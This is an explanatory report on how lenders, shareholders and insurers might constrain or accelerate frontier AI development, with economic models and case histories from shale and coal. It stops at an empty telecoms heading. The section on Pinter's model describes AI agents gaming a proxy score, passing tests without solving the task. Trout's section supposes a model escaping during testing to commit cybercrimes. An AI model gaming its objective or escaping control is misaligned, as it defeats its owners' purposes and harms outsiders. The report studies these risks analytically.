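# Pressure from banks and investors on AI developers, and whether it constrains frontier development

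## Who pays for frontier AI, and what a financial constraint would look like

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models of the day, and the companies that train them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Above all, they need compute, the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run the models. For years the large technology companies could pay for compute out of their own earnings. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), AI-focused companies needed to invest more than their internal cash flow could cover in 2025, and they turned to outside funding for the rest.

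Banks and investors can charge AI developers more for funding, attach conditions to it, or refuse to provide it. This could let them influence how fast AI advances, but a company can take an expensive loan on terms it dislikes and still train the same model on the same schedule.

The sums are large even compared with earlier infrastructure booms. *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* (Brown, 2026) reports an estimate of $10.3 trillion in AI infrastructure investment through 2032, or 3.6 percent of GDP. American railroad investment averaged about 2.4 percent of GDP between 1865 and 1890, according to figures in *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). JP Morgan data in *AI giants' funding ambitions test Wall Street's appetite for risk* (The Business Times, 2026) suggest that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will spend about as much on AI in 2026 as they have in total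 since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

### From investors to models and back

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), divides the industry into hardware makers, data centre owners and model developers, with considerable overlap. Nvidia and Broadcom design chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of them. The biggest data centre owners are the hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are smaller and often heavily indebted companies that rent out AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented their compute, while Alphabet owns data centres and also trains frontier models through Google.

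A data-centre campus that draws 200 megawatts uses about as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that it costs roughly $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for substations and grid connections, and $5.6 billion for chips and other computing equipment. About two thirds of the investors' money therefore goes on hardware that will age much faster than the building. Once the campus is running, a frontier developer rents it to train models and serve customers on the same sort of machines. Businesses pay by the volume of text the model processes, and other users pay a subscription. If all goes well, this revenue covers the rent, and the rent covers the interest on the loan that financed the campus.

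The money at the start of this chain comes partly from the hyperscalers' own profits and partly from outside. Van Nieuwerburgh cites Morgan Stanley analysts who expected outside capital to cover more than half of the roughly $2.9 trillion that hyperscalers would need for extra computing between 2025 and 2028. They expected about 70 percent of the borrowed part to be private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. Insurers often supply the money that these funds lend. Blackstone, one of the largest investment firms, invests money for insurers, and its president wants them to lend more against AI chips, according to Observer's *Why Blackstone’s President Jon Gray Compares A.I. Chips to Airplanes* (2026). Banks lend both directly and to the private credit funds that compete with them. The US Federal Reserve put the largest American banks' exposure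 to technology firms, data-centre developers, credit funds and related borrowers at close to $1 trillion, according to Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026).

Lenders to a data centre care a great deal about who the tenant is. When Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public credit rating or could have supported financing on this scale alone. They got their compute through hyperscalers and, in effect, relied on the hyperscalers' credit. The Irish Times' *Will the US's gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (2026) describes the usual mechanism. A company with strong credit signs a long lease with a data-centre builder that has weaker credit, and the builder shows its lenders the lease as proof that it will receive rent. A company with strong credit can also give a backstop, which is a promise to cover the lenders'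 losses or a tenant's missed payments. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reported that Nvidia has done this for enough of its customers that people in the markets worry about a "Bank of Nvidia".

As a result, loans that look separate may all depend on a few payers. Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su explain in a later paper, summarised in Market Business News' *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread*, that if a large tenant stops paying at one site, lenders to its other sites face the same trouble. A change of mind about a single frontier developer could therefore affect the financing of several projects with different owners and banks.

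Hyperscalers and chipmakers have put more than $100 billion of equity into model developers and cloud startups, which then spend it on chips and compute from the companies that invested. In a speech covered by Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr called this circular financing. He added that the stakes are small for the large companies and critical for the small ones. Such investors are an unlikely source of restraint, because they earn more when the companies they fund buy more chips and compute.

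### What a shareholder gets and what a lender gets

A shareholder holds equity, which is part ownership of the company and gives a claim, with no upper limit, on whatever is left after everyone else has been paid. Debt is a promise of fixed payments, so a lender gets back at most the loan plus the agreed interest, however well the borrower does.

Suppose a company builds a data centre with $8 billion of loans and $2 billion from shareholders, and will owe the lenders $9 billion when the loans fall due. If the business is worth $30 billion by then, the lenders receive $9 billion and the shareholders keep $21 billion. If it is worth $12 billion, the shareholders keep only $3 billion, but the lenders still receive $9 billion, so they gain nothing from the higher value. If it is worth $6 billion, the lenders take all of it, losing a third of what they are owed, and the shareholders receive nothing.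 In general, if the business is worth *V* and owes *D*, lenders receive the smaller of *V* and *D*, and shareholders receive the rest.

The split in this example is realistic. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that debt commonly pays for 70 to 80 percent of data-centre buildings and their power supply, but a much smaller share of the industry's total investment, because hyperscalers buy a lot of the computing equipment with their own money. Lenders also divide the risk among themselves. Senior lenders have first claim on the collateral, and second-lien lenders charge more because their claim comes second.

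Shareholders and lenders also leave in different ways. A loan comes due on a set date, and a borrower that cannot repay it from its own cash has to persuade someone to lend again. A shareholder who loses confidence sells to another investor, which leaves the company's cash unchanged. A lower share price hurts the company later if it wants to sell new shares, pay staff in stock or buy another business.

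### How financiers can apply pressure

Financiers can charge more for their money. For a borrower, that means a higher spread, the extra interest above a safe benchmark, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). They can lend less than the borrower asked for, or nothing. They can set contract terms, such as a guarantee from a richer company, a cap on further borrowing, or a lease that the tenant cannot easily leave. They can also try to persuade the company, privately or publicly, though they have no legal right to insist and their only leverage is that the company will need money again. Shareholders can vote, mainly on who sits on the board, but founders often hold special shares that let them outvote everyone else. Lenders ordinarily have no vote, and they have the most influence before they sign a contract and after the borrower breaks a promise in it.

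The financing of Hyperion, a two-gigawatt data centre for Meta, shows how price and terms combine. Meta sold 80 percent of the project to the private credit firm Blue Owl, and in October 2025 their joint venture borrowed $27 billion. The lenders wanted steady rent for two decades, but Meta wanted to be free to leave if the technology changed. They settled on five successive four-year leases, with a guarantee that Meta will pay the difference if it leaves early and the site sells for less than a fixed minimum. The venture pays 6.58 percent interest. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that this is at least 100 basis points more than Meta would have paid on its own bond, or over $5 billion of extra interest over the life of the debt.

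Meta voluntarily accepted a more expensive loan because the arrangement kept the debt off its balance sheet, which protected its credit rating and, more importantly in Van Nieuwerburgh's view, its share price. Nothing in his account suggests that this concern for shareholders made the data centre smaller.

### Four tests

Hyperion is a warning against treating every sign of financial strain as a slowdown in AI. Four questions keep the possible effects apart:

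1. Did money cost more?
2. Did financiers refuse it?
3. Did the project move to a richer builder?
4. Did a frontier model arrive later, smaller or different?

Higher cost is the easiest form of financial constraint to observe, but interest rates also move for reasons unrelated to AI. The Bank of England reported in July 2026 that conflict in the Middle East had pushed them up around the world. The spread is a better guide than the headline rate because it excludes most of these effects. Even a wide spread may not change plans, since a company that expects to earn 30 percent a year on its chips has little reason to cancel the order because the loan costs 10 percent instead of 8. Higher cost matters more to a borrower with thin margins. *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026) quotes Barr as saying that the cost of capital had risen significantly for the weaker companies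 most dependent on outside funding.

A failed deal constrains a borrower only if no other financier fills the gap on terms the borrower can accept. SGGP's *Ngân hàng dè dặt với các khoản vay đầu tư hạ tầng*, a Vietnamese press summary, reports that Nebius could not carry out a bond sale planned for September 2026 and signed a $3.5 billion secured loan with Citigroup in October. Bond investors were reluctant, but the company still got money by pledging collateral.

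If a neocloud cannot borrow to buy chips, the chipmaker can sell them to a hyperscaler with cash, and a frontier developer can rent them from the new owner. This may ruin the neocloud's shareholders and concentrate compute in fewer hands, but the world's stock of compute grows as before. Frontier development slows only if the transfer takes a long time.

### Why a delayed model is hard to blame on money

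If a developer released a model in the autumn of 2027 that outsiders had expected in the spring, those outsiders would not be able to tell what had delayed it. A lender might have withdrawn funding for a data centre, the local utility might have connected the site six months late, or the chips might have arrived late. A regulator might have asked for more tests, the developer's own staff might have thought the model unsafe to release, or the training run might have gone badly.

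Researchers can't observe how that year would have gone if the developer had got its loan and everything else had stayed the same, so they can't settle the matter directly. Economists often compare companies that lost their funding with similar companies that did not. That works when there are hundreds of companies, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and they differ from one another in many ways. The same markets also finance most of them, so when one has trouble raising money, others tend to as well.

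Timing adds to the difficulty because developers order compute years ahead. Investors lent the money for Hyperion in 2025, and it should open in 2029. In October 2026, Blackstone and three banks announced financing for chips that Anthropic will lease for five years, with deliveries expected to begin in 2027, as Observer reports. Models released in a given month run on capacity that somebody paid for well before. If lenders turn cautious in autumn 2026, a busy release schedule that winter is poor evidence that their caution has no effect. Any effect might not show for a year or more, by which time lenders may have changed their minds again.

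A shortage is the binding constraint if easing it would raise output and easing the others would not. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks that in many places the binding constraint is electricity, because grid capacity, transmission and permits can take several years to secure. The Bank of England lists many other inputs that could hold back construction, including memory chips, the machines that make them, cooling equipment and water. If a site must wait two years for a substation, a cheaper loan will not help it open sooner. The binding constraint can also differ between companies at the same time. A hyperscaler may be waiting for power while a neocloud that has power is waiting for money.

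These causes also interact. A data centre that falls behind schedule earns no rent, which gives lenders good reason to charge its owner more. Someone who sees expensive credit and a late data centre could easily mistake which came first. Developers can also hide the effect of a constraint unintentionally. A developer short of compute may move chips from paying customers to its next training run, so that the model arrives on time and the shortage shows up as slower service or lost sales. If the developer trains a smaller model instead, the effect is even harder to detect, because outsiders rarely know how large a model it had planned.

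Strong evidence of a financial constraint would have to trace one case in which a loan fails, work at the site stops, nobody else takes over the chips, and the developer postpones or shrinks a particular training run because it lacks the compute. Evidence for only the first part of that sequence is still useful, but it supports a claim about loans or building sites, and any conclusion about models is an inference.

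### Pressure to go faster

Financiers may also push developers to move faster. The Business Times describes the largest AI companies as betting that investors' fear of missing out on returns will outweigh their fear of paying too much. A shareholder who fears missing out wants more chips and an earlier release. Even a nervous lender may want speed once it has made the loan, because an empty data centre earns no revenue to pay the interest.

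*The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026) describes a loop that could make this stronger. When customers commit to buying compute for years ahead, investors value the supplier more highly, which lets it borrow more and build more infrastructure. The loop can also reverse if investors begin to doubt that customers will keep their commitments, because the supplier's valuation then falls and it can borrow less.

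Whether outside finance constrains AI developers depends on what it is compared with. It has almost certainly let them build compute faster than if they could spend only what they earned, even at painfully high interest rates. It is a constraint only in comparison with unlimited cheap loans, which is usually the comparison people have in mind when they say investors are slowing AI. A lender who becomes cautious after years of generosity can be both speeding up development by the first comparison and slowing it by the second.

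## Which risks lenders and shareholders have reason to care about, in economic theory

Suppose a bank can lend to the government for a year at 4 percent with no risk, and a data-centre company asks it for a one-year loan of $100 million. The bank sees a 5 percent chance that the company will default, in which case it expects to get back 40 percent of the loan. To do as well on average as it would by lending to the government, the bank has to charge the company about 7.4 percent interest.

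In general, if *s* is the safe rate, *p* the chance of default and *R* the share of the loan that the lender recovers, the break-even rate *r* solves

(1 − *p*)(1 + *r*) + *pR* = 1 + *s*.

If the chance of default rises from 5 to 10 percent, the break-even rate rises to about 11.1 percent, and the spread over the safe rate more than doubles, from about 340 basis points to about 710. Recovery matters just as much. With a 10 percent chance of default but 80 percent recovered, the bank needs only 6.7 percent, less than it needs from the company with a 5 percent chance of default and worse collateral. Real lenders also want to cover their costs and earn something for bearing risk, so they would charge more than these rates.

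Only *p* and *R* depend on the borrower, so a lender has reason to ask whether the data centre will open on time, whether the tenant will keep paying, whether a cheaper rival will take the tenant's customers, and what second-hand chips will sell for in three years. A shareholder asks the same questions and also wants to know how large the profits could become.

### Harm to people outside the deal

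Suppose that each year the company's AI model has a 1 percent chance of doing $50 billion of damage to strangers. If nobody can make the company pay for the damage, and it loses no customers as a result, *p* and *R* don't change and the bank still asks for 7.4 percent. If a court would make the company pay, and the bill would bankrupt it, the chance of default rises to about 6 percent and the break-even rate to about 8.1 percent.

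If the damage were $5 trillion instead, the rate would still be 8.1 percent, because the bank can't lose more than it lent. Shareholders have the same protection, since the law normally limits their loss to what they paid for their shares. Lenders and shareholders therefore have a financial reason to care about harm to outsiders only to the extent that someone makes the company bear it, and any harm beyond what bankrupts the company adds nothing to their losses.

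Courts, regulators who shut a product down and customers who leave can all cause a developer to lose money. Much of this depends on the law. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices compulsory. A lender has little reason to check whether a borrower keeps a voluntary promise if breaking it costs the borrower nothing.

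Some investors may refuse to fund a dangerous project on moral grounds, but their refusal constrains the developer only if other investors do not replace them.

### Why a bank may refuse instead of charging more

Some borrowers may be unable to get a loan at any interest rate, because the rate affects who applies. Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss showed this in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (1981). The break-even formula, which implies that any borrower can get a loan if it pays enough, leaves out this effect.

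Suppose companies are applying to a bank for $100 loans. Half have a safe project that turns $100 into $118 for certain. The other half have a risky project that turns $100 into $130 with 70 percent probability and into $40 otherwise. The bank can't tell them apart. If it charges 18 percent interest, both kinds borrow, and it gets back $106.30 per loan on average. If it charges 19 percent, the safe companies drop out because their projects no longer cover the interest. Only the risky companies are left, and even at 30 percent, the most they could pay, the bank would get back $103 on average, less than it gets at 18 percent. So it stops at 18 percent, and if it runs out of money to lend at that rate, it turns applicants away, including some who offer to pay more.

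An AI developer is a good candidate for this treatment because outsiders find it hard to judge whether its next model will sell, and it has commercial reasons to keep the details secret. The theory predicts that lenders may cut off such a borrower's credit quite suddenly, without first raising rates over a long period. It also predicts that collateral, or a lease signed by a rich tenant, will restore the borrower's access to credit, because the bank then needs to know less about how good the borrower is. Nebius turned to a secured loan when it could not carry out a bond sale, which fits this pattern.

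In this theory, banks turn away the borrowers they find hardest to judge, so a hyperscaler with years of public accounts can borrow for a dangerous project more easily than an obscure startup can for a harmless one.

### How debt changes what a developer wants to do

Once the money is lent, the borrower's incentives change. Michael Jensen and William Meckling described one such change, now usually called risk-shifting, in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). For example, a company that owes $9 billion might have to choose between a cautious plan that will make it worth $10 billion for certain and a gamble that will make it worth $20 billion with 40 percent probability and $1 billion otherwise.

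| | Company's average value | Lenders' share | Shareholders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious plan | $10 billion | $9 billion | $1 billion |
| Gamble | $8.6 billion | $4.2 billion | $4.4 billion |

The gamble is worse overall, but the shareholders prefer it because the lenders bear most of the loss if it fails. For a developer, the gamble might be one enormous training run, or a release rushed to win the market before a rival does. Lenders know this, which is one reason they limit further borrowing or tie a loan to a particular set of chips.

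Stewart Myers described the opposite problem, debt overhang, in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1977). Suppose a company owes $9 billion but will be worth only $6 billion. It could spend $2 billion on a project certain to add $3 billion to its value. Anyone who bought new shares to fund the project would get nothing back, because the extra $3 billion would all go to existing lenders, so the company passes up a worthwhile project. In theory, this is the clearest way for existing debt to slow a developer down.

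A company can get around debt overhang if its existing lenders agree to accept less, or if new lenders fund a special-purpose vehicle. This is a separate company that borrows the money and owns the new asset, so the old lenders have no claim on it. Nobody is likely to set one up for safety research, which produces nothing a lender could seize. Overhang can therefore block spending on precautions while new data centres still go ahead.

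Both problems are small for a company worth many times what it owes. They grow as the company nears insolvency, when it may be too willing to take risks and unable to raise money for sensible investments.

A frontier developer can be in this position without borrowing. It may have signed purchase commitments, which are contracts to pay for compute over several years, often whether or not it uses it. These payments come due on a schedule, as interest does, and if the developer fails, its suppliers lose money in much the same way lenders would.

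Fixed bills can also encourage an early release. Suppose a developer has $2 billion in cash and must pay $3 billion for compute in June. Releasing a new model now would earn it $1.5 billion by then, but three more months of safety tests would push that income past June. Without the bill, the delay would only cost the developer three months of sales, but with it the developer would default unless the supplier agreed to wait or new investors stepped in. A lender whose loan is also due in June has the same reason to want an early release and little reason to worry about an accident in September. A lender whose loan has ten years left has more to lose from an accident and might prefer the tests.

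*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses a more formal version of this idea by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric. In their model, a company that goes bankrupt loses its future profits as well as its present assets, so it tries to avoid bankruptcy. It may spend more on precautions than would be best for society if the main threat to its survival is a lawsuit after an accident, but it cuts precautions to save money if the main threat is weak profits. Trout thinks frontier startups are mostly in the second position, because they spend cash quickly and fear falling behind their rivals more than a rare disaster.

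Evidence from other businesses offers some support for this. Trout cites research linking low profit margins to less safe products and more workplace injuries, though companies short of money might also cut corners simply because they can't afford to be safer.

### Disasters that hit every company

Large investors might seem to be an exception, because a pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would lose money if an AI disaster damaged the whole economy, even if the developer responsible paid no compensation.

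One investor's decision barely changes the odds of a disaster. Suppose a loan for a data centre raises the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in ten thousand, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. A bank that would bear a thousandth of the losses has an expected loss of only $1 million, so it will make the loan if it expects to earn $2 million from it. If another bank would lend the money anyway, refusing would not reduce the first bank's expected loss.

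Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models this problem in a whole economy. The "market discipline" in the title acts on AI agents through wages and the prices of goods. The model has no lenders or defaults, but it has investors who decide how much compute to install.

Companies in the model hand their compute to AI agents. Each agent values its company's profit, but it also values a "proxy score", which it can raise by doing something its owner never wanted, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The owner knows this and can't control how the agent uses the compute. The more compute all the agents divert in this way, the likelier a common loss that destroys part of everyone's income. An agent with capacity *A* chooses how much to divert, *b*, so as to maximise

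*m*(*X*) · Π(*A* − *b*) + *f*(*b*),

where Π is the company's profit from the remaining compute, *f* is the proxy score, and *m*(*X*) is the fraction of profit that the company can expect to keep when total diversion is *X*.

If software agents all neglect their work, software companies have less use for human engineers, and engineers' wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. Since the agents care partly about profit, they divert less than they otherwise would.

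The common loss weakens this restraint. As *X* rises, companies become more likely to lose their income, so *m* falls while the proxy score keeps its full value. Useful work becomes less attractive by comparison, so agents divert more compute, which makes the loss even more likely. In one of Pinter's numerical examples, the same economy can settle with about 3 percent or about 87 percent of compute diverted, depending on what the agents expect one another to do.

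That example uses a disaster that destroys 99 percent of output. Pinter also asked four language models for plausible values. Each of their twelve central estimates led to a single outcome, with 1 to 7 percent of compute diverted and a 0.1 to 1.3 percent chance of a common loss. These estimates are guesses about inputs that nobody has measured, so they are weak evidence of how large the danger is.

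Investors in the model account for their own exposure to the common loss, but they ignore how their investment affects its probability, because each is too small to change it noticeably. They also ignore that building more AI pushes wages up, which weakens the restraint on the agents. As a result, they install too much compute. In one illustration, they choose 1 unit when 0.86 would be best for people.

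Share prices might not give much warning either. In the basic version of the model, for a given level of output and current consumption, a claim on company dividends is worth the same however likely the common loss is. The claim pays less after a disaster, but people value each dollar more when they are poor, and the two effects cancel exactly. The exact cancellation depends on Pinter's assumption about people's preferences (logarithmic utility). Even without that assumption, an investor may hold on to shares in a dangerous industry because the alternatives would suffer in the same disaster.

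The finding that investors build too much depends on treating the economy as a single sector. With two sectors, Pinter finds cases where they build too little in one of them. If makers of consumer devices install more AI and produce more, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, so agents in software companies have more reason to do useful work. Across 27 sets of assumptions, a small expansion of the sector in the device makers' role made people better off in 25, but reduced total diversion in only 14.

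Expensive credit may not make AI safer. Pinter studies a small charge on installed compute, which would discourage investment much as a higher interest rate would. In the main two-sector example, people gain if the charge applies to both sectors, but lose if it applies only to the sector whose growth was restraining diversion in the other. Lenders look at repayment, so they have no reason to direct their caution at the right sector.

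The escalating feedback between diversion and disaster also depends on the assumption that a disaster leaves the proxy score unchanged. If the disaster cut the score and profits in the same proportion, the feedback would disappear, but investors would still ignore their own contribution to the danger. In an extension with one sector, companies can also pay to check their agents' work. Moving a little money from compute to checking then makes people better off, which suggests that investors left to themselves spend too little on checking relative to compute.

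### Accidents that customers pay to avoid

Many AI failures are smaller and harm paying customers, who can take their business elsewhere. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the fine or reputational damage falls directly on the agency, not the supplier.

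The supplier moves first and decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each agency separately over the fee. Each agency can pay for extra safety training of its own, and finally they compete for customers. An agency's cost of serving each customer is

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β,

where *n* is the supplier's safety data, *k* is the agency's own, and *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model. The number *b* measures how expensive the avoidable accidents are, and β how quickly training reduces them. Because ρ is less than 1, the supplier's general-purpose data is less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own data.

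The supplier can profit from safety even though it never pays for an accident, because it can charge the agencies more for a safer model. But it gets only part of the gain. Suppose $10 million of extra training would save five agencies $3 million each, and bargaining gives the supplier half of any saving. The supplier would spend $10 million to earn $7.5 million, so it doesn't invest. The agencies would be willing to share the cost of the training, but they negotiate separately. More customers make the investment more attractive, since the supplier trains the model once and collects from all of them.

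Competition among the agencies has the opposite effect on their own spending. An agency that cuts its accident costs can take business from its rivals, so each spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But competition also reduces profits, which reduces the payoff from safety. Tsoy finds that as the agencies' services become more alike, total safety spending can first fall and then rise.

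For an investor, this kind of safety is an ordinary business expense that helps sell the product. A lender should welcome it too, since higher fees make repayment more likely. But Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophes and models errors that happen often enough for a company to learn from them and for customers to notice. The model also assumes that AI does not allow one agency to drive the others out of business.

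### Whether insurers would do better

An insurer that sells liability cover has a much more direct interest in harm to outsiders than a lender does, because it pays their compensation. If it covers a developer for $20 billion and sees a 1 percent chance each year of having to pay all of it, it needs an annual premium of at least $200 million. If better precautions would halve the risk, the premium could fall by $100 million, so the developer has reason to spend up to that much a year on them. A lender with $1 billion at stake, facing the same 1 percent risk of a ruinous judgment, would charge only about $7 million a year more in interest.

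Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, asks when insurance would reduce harm in practice. Insurance makes people less careful because someone else pays for their accidents, so an insurer has to more than offset this by inspecting its customers, pricing each one's risk, refusing cover or paying for safety research itself. Insurance can help only if something was already distorting the developer's decisions.

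Trout finds several such distortions in frontier AI. Developers are racing for market share. No single company wants to pay for safety research, because rivals can copy the results. One company's disaster would also damage the reputation of the others. Young companies with confident founders tend to underestimate rare events. An insurer cares less about who wins the race, and if it covered most of the industry, it could capture the benefits of safety research that would otherwise go to a developer's rivals.

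These distortions are worst for catastrophes that hurt people who are not customers, such as a model escaping during testing and committing major cybercrimes. Ordinary insurance hardly covers them. Trout expects existing policies to exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and estimates that a single company could buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover. A developer has little reason to buy even that much if a larger disaster would bankrupt it anyway. Trout therefore wants the law to require catastrophe cover, preferably from one specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. A developer could not satisfy the rule with an insurer that it alone owns.

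This is far from what the insurance market offers by itself. Even with such a law, an insurer's losses would be capped, as a lender's are. An insurer that has sold a $20 billion policy has the same reason to prevent a $20 billion accident as an equally likely $2 trillion one.

Trout and Tsoy disagree about whether it matters who is legally responsible. In Tsoy's model, shifting some of the existing liability from customers to the supplier changes only the fee, which rises to cover it. That is true if everyone can pay, but Trout considers companies that might not be able to. In 2025, when Trout wrote, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly have survived a $20 billion judgment, while several startups probably could not have. Startups' finances have changed a great deal since then, but it still matters who is liable when the liability is large enough to bankrupt the company that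 owes it.

Tsoy and Trout also disagree about the effects of competition between developers. Tsoy argues that rival suppliers would push fees down but leave spending on safety unchanged, as long as customers found it costly to switch. Trout expects rivalry to reduce the research that might prevent a catastrophe. The supplier Tsoy describes has no debts or compute contracts, so lower fees reduce its profits without putting it at risk of failure. A frontier developer with years of compute to pay for may not survive a fall in its fees, and safety research that brings in no revenue is one of the easier things to cut.

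## When investors have slowed other industries, and when they have not

Shale oil, coal and telecoms all lost outside funding they had relied on, and their histories show how often other financiers replaced it.

### Shale oil: shareholders who wanted cash

A shale well's output falls quickly, so a company has to keep drilling to hold its production steady. For years, American shale companies borrowed and sold new shares to pay for more drilling. When oil prices fell, investors found that their money had bought little of lasting value. They began to insist on dividends and share buybacks instead of growth, a policy the industry calls capital discipline.

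The Dallas Fed (2022), the regional central bank for Texas, surveyed oil and gas companies in March 2022, when oil cost about $103 a barrel. A new well needed about $56 a barrel on average to make a profit, so almost every producer could have made money by drilling more. Yet 59 percent of executives said investor pressure was the main reason listed producers were holding back. Another 11 percent blamed environmental and social concerns, and only 6 percent blamed government regulation (IEEFA, 2022). When asked what oil price would get listed producers growing again, 29 percent said it did not depend on the price.

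Large producers also planned cautiously for 2022, with a median increase in output of 6 percent, compared with 15 percent at small producers. A quarter of the large producers planned no increase. Large producers pumped more than 80 percent of the country's oil, so the small ones could not make up the difference.

This is fairly good evidence of financial pressure, but it has weaknesses. Only 20 large producers gave a growth figure. About a third of the executives worked for service companies, such as drilling contractors, so they were guessing at their customers' motives. Many said they couldn't find workers, pipe or sand. In a separate survey by the Kansas City Fed, companies ranked labour shortages, investor pressure, uncertain prices and supply problems among their main constraints, but still planned to raise output by 7.5 percent on average by the end of the year.

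According to the US Energy Information Administration, American crude production rose about 17 percent in 2018, when oil averaged roughly $65 a barrel, but only about 6 percent in 2022, when oil averaged about $95. In 2023 production passed its 2019 record, reaching 12.9 million barrels a day. Investors probably slowed the industry for a few years, though the pandemic and the shortages make it impossible to say by how much.

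An AI developer would lose more from such restraint than an oil producer does. An oil company that drills less sells less oil, but at the same price as its rivals, whereas a developer that trains a smaller model may lose its existing customers to a rival with a better one. In a July 2026 study for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, the economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul modelled AI investment as a contest for a few dominant positions. Companies in such a contest commit too much money, according to PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*. Shareholders who believe a dominant position would be valuable have reason to encourage this spending.

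### Coal: selling the shares and refusing the loan

While shale investors wanted better returns, some investors in coal and other polluting industries wanted the companies to shrink or change, and many tried to bring this about by selling their shares.

*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) estimates how much divestment raises a company's cost of capital, the return it must offer investors. The effect depends on how much money the sellers control, how much of the market they avoid, and how closely the avoided shares move with the rest of the market.

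Socially conscious investors hold less than 2 percent of American stock market wealth, and they avoid about a quarter of companies. Suppose those companies make up a quarter of the market by value, and investors with 2 percent of all shares sold all their shares in them. The remaining investors would have to increase the portion of their portfolios in those companies from 25 percent to about 25.5 percent. Shares in the avoided companies mostly rise and fall with other shares, so the change adds very little risk, and a tiny discount is enough to attract buyers.

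Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that divestment raises a company's cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or $440,000 a year on $10 billion of funding. Meta accepted a financing penalty more than 200 times as large on its Hyperion data centre. Berk and van Binsbergen calculate that socially conscious investors would need to hold over 80 percent of the market for divestment to have a significant effect. They also found that joining or leaving the index tracked by the world's largest social index fund had little effect on companies' share prices or cost of capital.

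Managers may react more strongly than this calculation implies. *Climate Capitalists* uses companies' conference calls to measure what managers believe their capital costs. Greener and browner companies gave similar figures until 2016, then diverged as sustainable investing surged. If managers base their plans on those beliefs, investors' preferences could influence companies even where market prices barely move.

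Banks' refusals to lend had much larger effects. Between 2014 and 2021, 82 banks published policies limiting their coal business. These banks had supplied about 60 percent of the industry's debt financing. *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024) scored each policy from 0 to 1 by the share of typical coal deals it ruled out. The Japanese bank MUFG, which stopped financing new coal power plants and mountaintop mines, scored 0.14. Barclays, which also planned to phase out general loans to companies that depended on coal, scored 0.93.

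They then calculated each coal company's exposure in a given year as

*E* = Σ *w*ᵢ*S*ᵢ,

where *w*ᵢ is the share of the company's financing that came from bank *i* in 2009 to 2013, and *S*ᵢ is the strength of that bank's policy. A company that had raised half its money through MUFG and half through Barclays would have an exposure of about 0.54 once both policies reached full strength. The shares date from before the policies, so a company could not change its score by switching banks. Green and Vallee also compared companies of similar size in the same country, which prevents them from mistaking a national decline in coal for the effect of a bank's policy.

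A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, a typical difference between companies, cut a company's annual borrowing by about 20 percent. Small companies' borrowing fell by about 36 percent, while the effect on large ones was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Green and Vallee found no sign that the companies replaced the lost loans by turning to new banks or selling more shares.

After 2015, a power plant whose owner had one standard deviation more exposure to the banks' exit policies was 41 percent more likely to close in a given year. Exposure did not predict closures before 2015, which makes it less likely that these banks simply had the weakest customers. The published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimates that the policies cut carbon dioxide emissions by 0.62 gigatons, down from the one gigaton estimated in the 2024 working paper. But world coal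 production was still growing, so the banks slowed particular companies without shrinking the industry.

Other bank policies have failed. *Can Banks Save Mountains?* finds no meaningful change in average lending or mining after earlier bank promises to stop funding mountaintop coal mining. Green and Vallee also cite a study of Operation Choke Point, a US government campaign that pressed banks to drop certain businesses. The affected companies fully replaced their lost loans, apparently because only a few banks had withdrawn. In coal, by contrast, the banks that adopted policies accounted for most of the industry's lending, and they largely kept to those policies.

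When an investor sells shares, the company's cash doesn't change, but a company whose bank won't renew a loan has to find the money elsewhere or sell assets. The old bank also knows the borrower well, and a new one may wonder why the borrower needs another lender. Offering a higher interest rate may not overcome that doubt, as in Stiglitz and Weiss's theory. Shares in a large company have many potential buyers, who need no such relationship with the seller or the company.

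Coal was also unusually easy to put pressure on, because its plants are expensive, take decades to pay for themselves, and often depend on loans that banks arrange. Data-centre builders also rely heavily on debt, but a hyperscaler can pay for many of its chips from its own earnings, so banks that copied the coal policies would put the most pressure on smaller builders. The banks would also have to agree on whom to refuse. A ban on loans for new data centres would affect hospitals' computing as well as frontier developers'. If the ban covered only loans to frontier developers, the separate companies that own the buildings and chips could still borrow.

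### Telecoms: the builders failed and the cables stayed

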